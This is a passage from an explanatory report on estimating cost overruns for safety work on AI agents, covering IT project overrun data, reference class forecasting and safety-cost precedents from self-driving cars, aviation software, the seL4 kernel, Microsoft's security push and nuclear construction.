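*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* adds two more possible causes, custom-built systems and rushed decisions, and recommends building from standard modules. It also reviews four older explanations: the field is young, software is intangible, goals are unclear, and the people affected resist the change. Its data neither prove nor rule out any of them. Some evidence suggests that working in smaller steps helps. In a comparison of 42 software projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, the median effort overrun was 1% for flexible development methods and 38% for sequential ones. But the teams chose their own methods, and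 those with easier projects may have chosen the flexible ones.

### The CHAOS figures

The Standish Group, an American research firm, publishes the widely known CHAOS reports. Its 1994 report put the average cost overrun at 189%. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken tried to explain why this was so much higher than the 33% or 34% found in three reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992.

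Jørgensen and Moløkken could not find a definition of the measure behind Standish's 189% figure for cost overruns. Standish's publications described it in three incompatible ways: as a 189% overrun on some projects, as a 189% overrun that included cancelled projects, and as a total cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of only 89%. When they checked 50 web documents that cited the figure, half reported a 189% overrun and half an 89% overrun. A recalculation from Standish's breakdown gave about 89%. The sample was also a problem, because Standish had asked IT executives to share "failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected the projects, Standish replied that explaining this would be like giving its business away.

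Standish later reported much lower overruns of 142% in 1996 and 43% in 2002. Its founder, Jim Johnson, was concerned about the first drop. According to InfoQ, Standish held back the 1996 survey while it investigated, and Johnson attributed the drop to changes in how companies developed software. Jørgensen and Moløkken thought it more likely that the later samples contained fewer failure stories.

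The CHAOS reports also sort projects into successful, challenged and failed. Arcidiacono (2026), in *Comparative Research on IT Project Failure Rates*, still uses these categories and reports that 50% of projects are challenged and 19% fail. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened in those projects. They also argued that managing by these definitions corrupts estimating. A company can turn challenged projects into successful ones by padding every budget, while a company that sets budgets at honest P50 estimates, which have a 50% chance of being exceeded, will overrun half of them and look badly run. A finding that half of all projects are challenged is therefore weak evidence about the quality of their forecasts.

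Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that overran by 146%. The report on its performance said this was not so bad, because the industry average was 189%.

### Baselines, scope and cancelled projects

The better datasets have problems too, starting with the date of the baseline. In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured overruns from the final business case. By then an organization has usually negotiated the budget and may have added a contingency of up to 15%. Their ratios therefore leave out any increase between the first rough figure and the final business case. This may be one reason why only 40% of their projects went over, compared with 60% to 80% in the older surveys. A safety team that gives a figure in the first week of an agent project should probably expect a larger overrun than the median ratio of 1.0 suggests.

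People also mean different things by an estimate. Jørgensen's *How to identify risky IT projects* reports a survey of what people had meant by estimates they had just given. About 37% had meant the effort needed under more or less ideal conditions, 27% the most likely effort, and only 5% the amount they were equally likely to exceed or stay below. Actual effort will nearly always exceed an estimate that assumes ideal conditions, even if the estimator understood the task perfectly.

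Managers can reset a project's baseline partway through. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) describes a £1 billion contract to computerize benefit payments, which two British public bodies, the Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters, awarded in May 1996. Before the end of that year, the managers re-baselined the project and extended system development from seven months to twelve. An overrun measured from the new plan would omit those five months. The government abandoned the project in 1999, when it was forecast to finish three years late and 30% over budget.

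Changes of scope distort the ratios in both directions. Added work looks like an overrun even if nobody misjudged the original job, as with the safer crossings on Los Angeles's Blue Line. The $1,500 workflow job had probably become a different job by the time it cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe no adjustment for such changes. Cuts can make a project seem under budget when it has lost most of its funding and delivered a fraction of the plan. In *Overspend?*, which covers 1,355 public-sector projects, half had suffered budget cuts averaging 75%. In the 2013 paper, which also relies mainly on US federal projects, only 6% of projects came in more than 30% under budget, so it is unclear how common deep cuts are. Where they are common, a median ratio near 1.0 is weaker evidence that the original estimates were accurate.

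Cancelled projects are missing from the 2022 data altogether. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including them would make the record look worse. This is true of the results but not necessarily of the overrun ratio, because a company that cancels a project halfway may have spent only half the budget. Jørgensen estimates that 10% to 20% of IT projects are never finished or bring the client little or no benefit. If a company pays the full budget for 100 projects and 15 of them produce nothing, each working system has cost 18% more than planned before any overrun. (The 2013 dataset has a related flaw. It counts a federal project as finished once it has spent 90% of its budget, so it can miss late costs.)

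The sample probably also understates typical overruns. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to share data, and firms that keep good records may manage projects better than most.

After these corrections, the share of projects with bad overruns is more dependable than the average size of those overruns. In the 2013 data, 17% of projects went over by more than 48%, and in the 2025 data, 18% went over by more than 50%. But the average overrun among these projects was 197% in one dataset and 453% in the other. A fair starting estimate for a new IT project is about a one in six chance of exceeding its approved budget by at least half. This estimate is less certain for agent safety work, which uses newer tools and isn't covered by any of these datasets.

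Companies can also limit their losses by stopping a project, so in practice they never face an infinite average. Suppose the retailer stops any project that reaches six times its budget. Projects that have already reached twice their budget would then cost an average of 3.3 times the budget if *a* is 2.1, and 4.3 times if *a* is 0.92. With a firm limit, the budget depends much less on the disputed value of *a*. But a retailer that stops at the limit has paid six times the planned cost of the safety work and still has no agent it can safely deploy.

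## Does correcting forecasts with past projects work?

If projects of one kind keep overrunning by similar amounts, a planner can add the usual overrun to the next estimate. Reference class forecasting does this systematically. It corrects the total without changing the details of the plan, using the distribution of overrun ratios from similar finished projects. In most tests, it has brought budgets closer to actual costs on average. The evidence that it makes forecasts for individual projects accurate is weaker.

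*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members, including Kahneman, guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The expert had known enough to make a better forecast but had not used that knowledge until asked. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

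### The calculation

The planner first chooses the reference class, which has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to contain only comparable projects. The next job is to collect each project's overrun ratio, measured from the stage that the new project has now reached. Whoever controls the money then decides what chance of an overrun to accept. If that chance is *q*, the uplift is

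uplift = *F*⁻¹(1 − *q*) − 1

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of projects in the class whose ratio is at or below *x*. *F*⁻¹ turns a share back into a ratio, so *F*⁻¹(0.8) is the ratio that 80% of the projects did not exceed.

Suppose the class contains ten projects with ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.0. The median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 1.25. Eight of the ten finished at or below 1.8. For a baseline estimate of $200,000, the budgets are as follows:

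| Budget | Ratio | Uplift | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1.25 | 25% | $250,000 |
| Mean | 1.625 | 62.5% | $325,000 |
| P80 | 1.8 | 80% | $360,000 |
| P90 | 2.4 | 140% | $480,000 |

Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 for investors with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others, and the P80 or higher for a project with no other source of money. But the P50 is too low for a large set of projects when the ratios are skewed towards large overruns. Ten projects with P50 budgets of $250,000 would have $2.5 million between them, but at these ratios they would cost $3.25 million, so a company with many projects needs to budget at the mean. IT projects have a median overrun of about zero but a far higher mean, so someone who funded a large set of them at the P50 would add almost nothing to the original estimates and run far short.

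Ten projects are also too few to estimate a P80 precisely. If they are a random sample of all similar projects, there is an 86% chance that the true P80 ratio lies between the sixth and tenth values, here 1.3 and 4.0, and an 11% chance that it is higher than all ten. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful results. With 25, the true P80 would lie between the 16th and 24th values about 95% of the time, which can still be a wide range if the largest overruns are far apart.

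### Tests on finished projects

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that reference class forecasting did better than two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, for both cost and time. In Monte Carlo simulation, the planner gives a range for each part of the project, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of totals. Earned value management is used once work is under way, and projects the final cost and date by comparing the work completed with the plan and the money spent.

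However, the test covered only a single construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 studies of the method. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, from construction in general down to finishing work in offices, and the method performed best only when the class closely resembled the project. It also ranked first for stability, but that was almost guaranteed because it makes one forecast at the start and never revises it. A follow-up with 23 finished construction projects also favoured the method.

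What makes two projects similar enough? Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, put this question to 76 project managers, then used the answers to sort 52 real projects into classes. They had published preliminary results in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, which show how much accuracy improved as they matched projects on more properties, such as industry or size:

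| Properties matched | Gain for time (percentage points) | Gain for cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

The gains are modest, and the best figures may be partly due to luck. Even if each of five properties split the 52 projects into only two groups, there would be 32 classes, averaging fewer than two projects each. The 2021 paper acknowledges that smaller classes make the results less reliable.

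When Servranckx and colleagues also allowed for the spread of past results, the forecasts became too pessimistic, and accuracy fell by an average of 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. A P80 budget is meant to exceed the actual cost most of the time, so this result is a poor reason to avoid one. But it does mean that a company should keep separate figures for what it expects the work to cost and for the higher amount it sets aside.

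The larger studies in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues are mostly favourable to reference class forecasting. Among 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before design work, but other statistical methods did better once the designs were ready. According to a study of 110 transport projects in Iceland, there was no urgent need for the method because the road administration's forecasts were already good. For the dismantling of nine American nuclear plants, reference class forecasting tended to do better than traditional estimates at high confidence levels, but traditional estimates sometimes did better at moderate ones.

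More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. One reviewed study examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015. Correcting the cost estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worth building, and the overall economic result would have been no better. An uplift raises the estimate for a well-run dam as much as for a badly run one, so good projects whose benefits only slightly exceed their costs are rejected along with the bad ones.

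A planner can reduce this problem by combining the outside view with evidence about the particular project. In one simulation study, a researcher started from the distribution for the class and updated it with a model of the project. The combined forecast had smaller errors than forecasts based on either the class or the model alone. Other researchers give more weight to the past projects that most resemble the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues find these combinations promising, but note that most tests of them are small.

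### Britain's uplifts for transport projects

Most of these tests apply the method to projects that were already complete, so they can't show what happens when planners know in advance that their figures will be corrected. Britain offers evidence on this, because the Treasury has required such corrections for large public projects since 2003. The transport ministry published its own uplifts in 2004, based on Flyvbjerg's data. The 2020 update came from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of the same data.

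| | Projects, 2004 | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | Projects, 2020 | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

With more data, the P50 uplift for rail fell by half, and the P80 uplift for roads rose by almost half. Judging by the later data, a road budget set with the 2004 table's P80 uplift had less than an 80% chance of being enough, so even official figures based on 172 projects can be quite inaccurate.

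The update also compares forecasts made at different stages of planning. As a project moves from its first outline to the final business case, the risk of an extreme overrun shrinks much more than the typical overrun does. An early estimate therefore needs a much larger P80 uplift than a late one, but only a slightly larger P50 uplift.

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, on Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2. The promoter put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Ove Arup, an engineering firm that reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead and arrived at a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. It warned that even these could be too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the final business case, which this one had not reached. According to Wikipedia's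 *Reference class forecasting*, the tram opened three years late in 2014 and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. Arup's P80 was closer to that than the promoter's total, though the comparison is loose because the scheme changed in the meantime. One project in five should exceed an accurate P80, so a single bad result doesn't discredit the method.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the main evaluation of the British rule. It covers 39 large transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that were complete before 2019. They overran their budgets by 5% on average. In a Treasury study of 50 large public projects from the twenty years before the rule, the average overrun was 38%.

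That comparison makes the method look more effective than it was. The earlier group covered large public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. Budgets in the later group also included the uplift, which reduced the measured overruns. The UK government's 2020 update found that 202 British roads cost an average of 20% more than their base estimates, which exclude any allowance for risk. Against budgets that included the 15% P50 uplift, the same roads would have overrun by about 4% (1.20 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.04), close to Park's figure of 4.7% for roads.

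The rule probably had the effect expected from simple arithmetic. It gave the government more accurate budgets, but there is little sign that it made roads cheaper or engineers better at estimating. The match with the arithmetic is also weak evidence that planners didn't cheat by cutting their base estimates to cancel out the uplift, since that would have produced larger overruns. This is only a rough check, because the two datasets may overlap and the 20% average leaves out extreme results.

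Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose sponsors had used Monte Carlo simulation. The British budgets were set to have a 50% chance of being met, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in ten. The American budgets were set to have a 70% chance of being met, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

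Individual forecasts were still poor. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. As in the student experiment with the computer exercise, the correction removed most of the average error but left large misses in both directions. Park's data also leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete.

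### Budgets set at a percentile

Other governments require budgets with a stated chance of being enough, though they don't necessarily base that chance on past overruns. In Norway, outside reviewers examine large public projects before parliament votes on the money. They estimate a P50 and a P85, the budgets with a 50% and an 85% chance of being enough. Parliament normally approves an amount close to the P85, while the agency in charge of the project has to aim for the P50.

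NASA requires 70% joint confidence, meaning a 70% chance that a project will meet both its budget and its schedule. This is stricter than requiring a 70% chance of meeting each one separately. If cost and schedule were independent, a project would need about 84% confidence in each (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70). Because late projects usually cost more, the confidence needed in each is between 70% and 84%.

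Rules like these depend on the accuracy of the distribution behind the percentile. A sponsor who supplies narrow ranges for a simulation will get a low P70, and the American transport projects show that a stated 70% can be far from the truth. Norway's outside reviewers have less reason than a sponsor to distort the figures, but they may still be taking an inside view of the project's risks.

### Choosing the class and guarding the reserve

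A planner can change the correction by changing which past projects are in the class. In the ten-project example, suppose the sponsor argues that the projects with ratios of 2.4 and 4.0 had unusual problems and don't belong. Without them, the P50 uplift falls from 25% to 15%, and the lowest uplift that covers at least 80% of the projects falls from 80% to 50%. The sponsor may sincerely believe the argument, since people tend to think their own project is different. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend clear written criteria for which projects count, and a separate team to apply the correction. The criteria work best if the team sets them before anyone looks at the ratios. Choosing the class is one of the hardest parts of the method for AI agents, because there are few finished projects to choose from.

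Planners can also lower the base estimate to offset the expected uplift. If the rule adds 80% and the sponsor wants the committee to see $200,000, the sponsor can submit $111,000. That project will eventually enter the class with a high ratio and raise the next uplift, but the next sponsor can submit an even lower estimate.

Flyvbjerg thought in 2006 that the method had little potential where planners understate costs on purpose, because they don't want accurate forecasts. But Kahneman told Park that it could correct deliberate bias too, as long as independent agencies did the checking. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman. The two views are compatible, however, because Flyvbjerg was describing planners who could choose whether to correct their forecasts, and the Treasury made the correction compulsory.

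One Danish case is less encouraging. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed the budgeting of a public project worth billions of kroner and found that reference class forecasting had not improved the estimates. He concluded that bias is unavoidable in producing an estimate and that trying to counteract it is futile. Bias may well be unavoidable, but the claim of futility is too strong to rest on one project, given that British budgets came out about right on average.

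Another objection is that a project given a larger budget may spend it whether or not it needs to. Flyvbjerg concedes that contractors who can see a reserve have less reason to control costs, and recommends tight contracts. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's current guidance on appraising projects, still requires an adjustment for optimism, but says the project should typically not receive the resulting contingency. Instead, the organization overseeing the project uses that sum to plan its own reserves. A retailer could do the same by giving its safety team $250,000 and keeping another $110,000 with the finance director, who releases it when the team can show what has gone wrong.

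Park's results count against the strongest form of this objection. The median British project finished 5% under its uplifted budget, so many teams left money unspent. The data can't rule out that they would have spent even less with a smaller budget.

Sponsors may also refuse to pay. By the 2004 figures, a rail project needed an uplift of 68% to have a 90% chance of staying within budget, which would turn a $1 billion request into $1.68 billion. Cantarelli and colleagues ask whether a compromise of 20% to 30% would be too little to prevent overruns but enough to encourage waste. In the ten-project example, even a 20% uplift would have helped, raising the number of projects that stayed within budget from two to five.

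### What a percentile leaves out

The P50 and P80 are fairly reliable even though IT costs have a fat tail, as the power law fitted to them suggests. Critics doubt that any percentile from such data can be trusted. But if the worst of the ten projects had cost 40 times its estimate instead of four, the P80 would still be 1.8, while the mean ratio would have risen from 1.6 to 5.2. Higher percentiles are less reliable because they depend on very few projects. In a class of ten, the P90 is the second-worst result.

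A P80 also doesn't show how far the remaining fifth of projects can exceed it. The Green Book warns that even P90 values often fail to capture rare and extreme costs. Covering such costs in advance would take uplifts of 200% or 300%, which hardly anyone can afford. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner therefore advise planners to find the most likely causes of an extreme overrun and deal with them early.

The Green Book allows departments to reduce their uplift in proportion to the risk they have prevented, but requires them to include the cost of prevention in the project's main budget. Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has a statistical basis for saying how much a given precaution should reduce the uplift. A team that has isolated its agent in a sealed environment can reasonably expect a smaller chance of disaster, but it would be guessing if it lowered its uplift from 80% to 50% for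 that reason.

### The dispute over bias

The construction researcher Peter Love and his colleagues blame most overruns on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting, rather than on optimism and deception. They argue that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and that the teams of estimators on large projects may correct one another's errors. In Forster's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (2018), Love accuses Flyvbjerg of having "fooled many people", and Flyvbjerg replies that research shows reference class forecasting works.

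Love's criticism of the explanation has some merit, because Flyvbjerg's case for bias relies partly on ruling out other causes. Batselier and Vanhoucke reasoned similarly. They found no sign of optimism in their data and, according to Cantarelli and colleagues, attributed the errors to deliberate misrepresentation without direct evidence. Most studies in the review found optimism a plausible cause, but some found no optimism and others found pessimism. Love has since written with other researchers that bias and honest error both contribute.

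Flyvbjerg's reply is correct, but it doesn't settle what causes overruns. The formula uses only past ratios, so it can work whether those ratios came from optimism, lies or bad ground under a bridge. The causes still matter, though, because the formula works only if they stay about as strong as they were. If late changes of scope caused most of a company's past overruns, and it now fixes the scope at the start, its old ratios will be too high. If optimism caused them, fixing the scope will make less difference and the company should keep the full uplift.

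Love and his colleagues also object that past results measure only known risks and can't account for events nobody has foreseen. This is partly mistaken, because earlier projects had unforeseen problems too, and the cost of those problems is already in the ratios. But the objection holds for problems of a kind or size that no project in the class has met. Such problems are more likely with a new technology, and past projects can't show how much to allow for them.

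## What did safety cost in other fields, and how wrong were the plans?

Records of IT and transport projects show overruns for the whole project, without separating out the safety work. Five cases from other fields come closer to isolating that work. The numbers that matter in each are how much safety added to the cost and how far off the plan was, but most of the cases supply only one of them.

| Case | What safety added | How far the plan missed |
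|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Unknown | Launches took 1.6 to more than 4 times as long as promised |
| Aviation software | From about a quarter more to over double | No general record |
| seL4, a verified kernel | 2 to 10 times, depending on the comparison | No published plan |
| Windows security push | $100–200 million and two months of halted work | About 2 times the planned length |
| Nuclear construction | About 30% of the cost growth, for one building only | 2.1 to 3.8 times the cost, 1.5 to 2.2 times the time |

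### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for AI agents. They act on their own among people who never chose to deal with them, and they can do damage before anyone steps in. Developers have also given dates in their public promises, so the misses are easy to measure.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2012: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expects ordinary people to experience self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, by then a company named Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
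| November 2017: General Motors plans a large commercial service in dense cities for 2019, through its subsidiary Cruise | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, with about 30 cars, at night, in part of San Francisco |
| March 2018: Waymo and Jaguar announce up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, so by about 2022 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all makes in October 2026 |
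| April 2019: Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's robotaxis had driven a total of one million unsupervised miles by September 2026 |

If the promised time runs from each promise to the last date that would have kept it, Google took 1.6 times as long as promised and Cruise took 2.2 times as long. Tesla has already taken more than four times as long and is still far from a million cars. The ratio understates Cruise's delay, because 30 cars running at night is a much smaller service than the one General Motors had described.

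Driverless services are now a real business, at least for Waymo. It operates in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it will reach the 2018 figure about five years late.

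*Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) gives Tesla's total. Musk had expected 1 million robotaxis in 2020. Waymo was about 200 million miles ahead of Tesla at that point, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

Much of the delay comes from failures so rare that developers discover them only on the road. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, which it was designed to do after a collision for safety. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

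Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND worked out in 2016 how much driving it would take to rule out rare failures statistically. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). A developer who wants 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers needs that chance to be 5% or less, which gives

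*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is as safe would take about 275 million miles without a death. If the developer substantially changes the software during testing, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their spending went on safety, and the companies may not know either, because driving well and driving safely are mostly the same engineering problem. Google's timeline gives one loose indication. Its engineers needed less than two years, up to 2010, to build a car that could complete ten difficult 100-mile routes with a person ready to take over. A public service with nobody at the wheel took another ten years, though some of that time went on new sensors and vehicles rather than on safety.

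The promises are imperfect forecasts because executives made them to investors, customers and lawmakers, and they may have been as much advertising as planning. The engineers' internal schedules could have been more realistic. The self-driving record is therefore better evidence of what a company announces than of what its safety team believes.

### Aviation software

Aviation has many estimates of what safety costs but very few published plans to compare with results. DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, assigns each program a level based on the worst thing its failure could cause. The developer must then show that it has met the objectives listed for that level.

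| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The higher levels also require more thorough tests. Suppose a program pays a refund only if the item has come back and the purchase is less than 30 days old. At level C, the tests have to run every line of the program. At level B, they also have to make each decision come out both ways, which takes two tests here, one where the refund is paid and one where it is refused. At level A, they also have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes a third test, because one refusal has to result from a missing item alone and another from an old purchase alone. Decisions in flight software can have many more conditions.

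Most of the published cost estimates come from consultants who help companies through certification. Their estimates range from about a quarter more than ordinary software, for an experienced team, to more than double, for a team new to the standard. The consultants usually put the biggest increase between levels D and C and only a few per cent between B and A, which fits the number of objectives at each level.

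The estimates are not very good. The consultants sell services to the companies they advise, and they rarely publish the projects behind their figures. COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues fitted to 161 software projects using some expert judgement, is more independent. It adds 26% to the effort when a failure could endanger life. However, the model covers software in general, and its 1981 predecessor added 40%. More fundamentally, hardly anyone builds the same flight software both with and without certification, so every percentage is relative to a hypothetical program.

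DO-178C also checks whether the software meets its requirements, but does much less to check whether the requirements are right. On Boeing's 737 MAX, the software behaved much as its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. When the second happened, in March 2019, Boeing was already working on a fix, and the US regulator expected to make the changes mandatory by the end of April, about seven weeks later. The aircraft returned to service in the United States in November 2020, twenty months after the crash, because further testing had exposed another fault in the flight computers and regulators had added demands of their own. The overrun ratio was about 12. This is one of the worst cases in the industry's history, so it is weak evidence about a typical certification project.

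### A kernel with a proof

An operating-system kernel is the core program that controls what other software on a computer may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, reported that they had built a small kernel, seL4, and proved mathematically that its 8,700 lines of code behave as specified. seL4 is one of the few projects where the same team recorded how much effort it took to build a program and how much it took to show it was correct.

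Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, the team spent 9 on tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 on seL4 itself. The multiple depends on which of these count:

| Comparison | Person-years | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Everything spent, against building the kernel | 22.2 against 2.2 | 10 |
| Without the reusable tools | 13.2 against 2.2 | 6 |
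| A repeat of the project, against a kernel built in the usual way | 8 against 4 | 2 |

Only the first two rows are measurements. The last row uses the team's forecast that a second kernel of this kind would need 6 person-years of proof, and a standard formula's estimate for conventional development. The choice of row matters to anyone who uses such comparisons to guess what safe AI would cost, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does.

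Klein and colleagues also recorded how much work later changes took. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Proving everything again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. An estimate based on the size of the change would have been far too low.

The paper doesn't give the team's original estimate, so seL4 is evidence about what assurance costs but not about how accurate the plan was. The evidence is also dated, because AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs in days. And the result covers a small program with an exact specification. A proof requires such a specification, and nobody has written one for "settle this customer's complaint fairly".

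### The Windows security push

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped developing the next version of Windows for servers so that its engineers could look for security flaws. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002), published that February while the work was still going on, reported that Microsoft had suspended development for one month. In July the chairman, Bill Gates, told customers that the company had expected the halt to last 30 days but that it had taken nearly twice as long, which gives an overrun ratio for time of about 2. Internet News' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* quotes Gates as putting the cost at more than $100 million. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a cost estimate in advance, but *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reports that most of the money went on the halt in coding, so the cost probably grew roughly in line with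 the time.

The planners did have a precedent. Steve Lipner, who helped run the push, said in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that his team had copied the outline of a similar exercise from late 2001, which involved one to two thousand people working on a new component of Microsoft's .NET software. The Windows push involved almost nine thousand people and a lot of older code. One earlier project is a very small reference class, and the .NET exercise was easier in ways the planners could have listed beforehand. Other product teams at Microsoft then held their own pushes, which took one to two months. With those results, a planner could have given the next team a reasonable range for how long its push would take.

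Even the final cost is uncertain. In January 2003 Mike Nash, a Microsoft vice president, put it at ten weeks and $200 million, according to *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* (Singer, 2003). Microsoft (2003) also reports ten weeks, but with more than 11,000 engineers instead of Gates's 8,500. These later totals may include training or work on other products. But Gates's $100 million looks low. If 8,500 people stopped their usual work for two months, that is about 1,400 person-years at roughly $70,000 each. This would have covered little more than salaries, and certainly not the cost of releasing a product late.

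In March 2002, *Windows .NET Server Delayed* (Cherry, 2002) reported that Microsoft had moved the release to the end of the year and had hinted that security was the reason, though other development problems may have contributed. The software went on sale in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003. By the end of the two-month security push, engineers had found many flaws but had only started to fix them, so the remaining repairs went into the ordinary schedule. The push took about 5% of the roughly three years between Windows 2000 and this release, but security's true share must be higher because that figure leaves out the later repairs.

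A later release, Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, went further off plan. It was a free update that turned into a large security project. The manager who took it on first imagined about three months of work, but according to *Programming Windows*, it took more than a year and the result bore little resemblance to the original plan. It took more than four times as long as planned partly because the scope changed, as Microsoft kept deciding that the product needed to be safer. Safety work is especially prone to this because successfully finding a problem gives the team a reason to do more.

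Microsoft concluded that it had started its security work too late. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, write that the security pushes squeezed into a few weeks work that teams should have spread across development, and that this significantly affected schedules. The company then made security part of every stage, including a final review by a separate team two to six months before completion. Lipner and Howard maintain that this need not add unreasonable costs, but they give no figure. They offer some evidence that the work helped. In its first two years, the web server in Windows Server 2003 needed one security bulletin, for a part that was off by default. They acknowledge that the numbers are still small.

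### Nuclear power

Nuclear construction has the best data on missed plans. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* compares estimates with results for 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977. The costs are in constant dollars and exclude interest, so inflation and interest can't explain the gap between estimated and actual costs. The ratios below are calculated from the report's averages for each group of plants.

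| Construction began | Plants | Final cost ÷ estimate at the start | Final cost ÷ estimate at the halfway point | Actual time ÷ planned time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The utilities raised their estimates as work went on, but never by enough. When a plant was half built, their estimate was still typically about half of the final cost. Even when a plant was 90% complete, the final cost was 7% to 27% above the estimate at that point. The errors for the two most recent groups are understated, because those groups include eight unfinished plants for which the agency used the latest estimate as the final cost.

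Safety regulation tightened throughout the period, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the agency could not separate the effect of new rules from that of poor management because both made projects longer. Under the same national regulator, utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. This suggests that management mattered a good deal, although the more capable utilities may have been more likely to manage their own construction.

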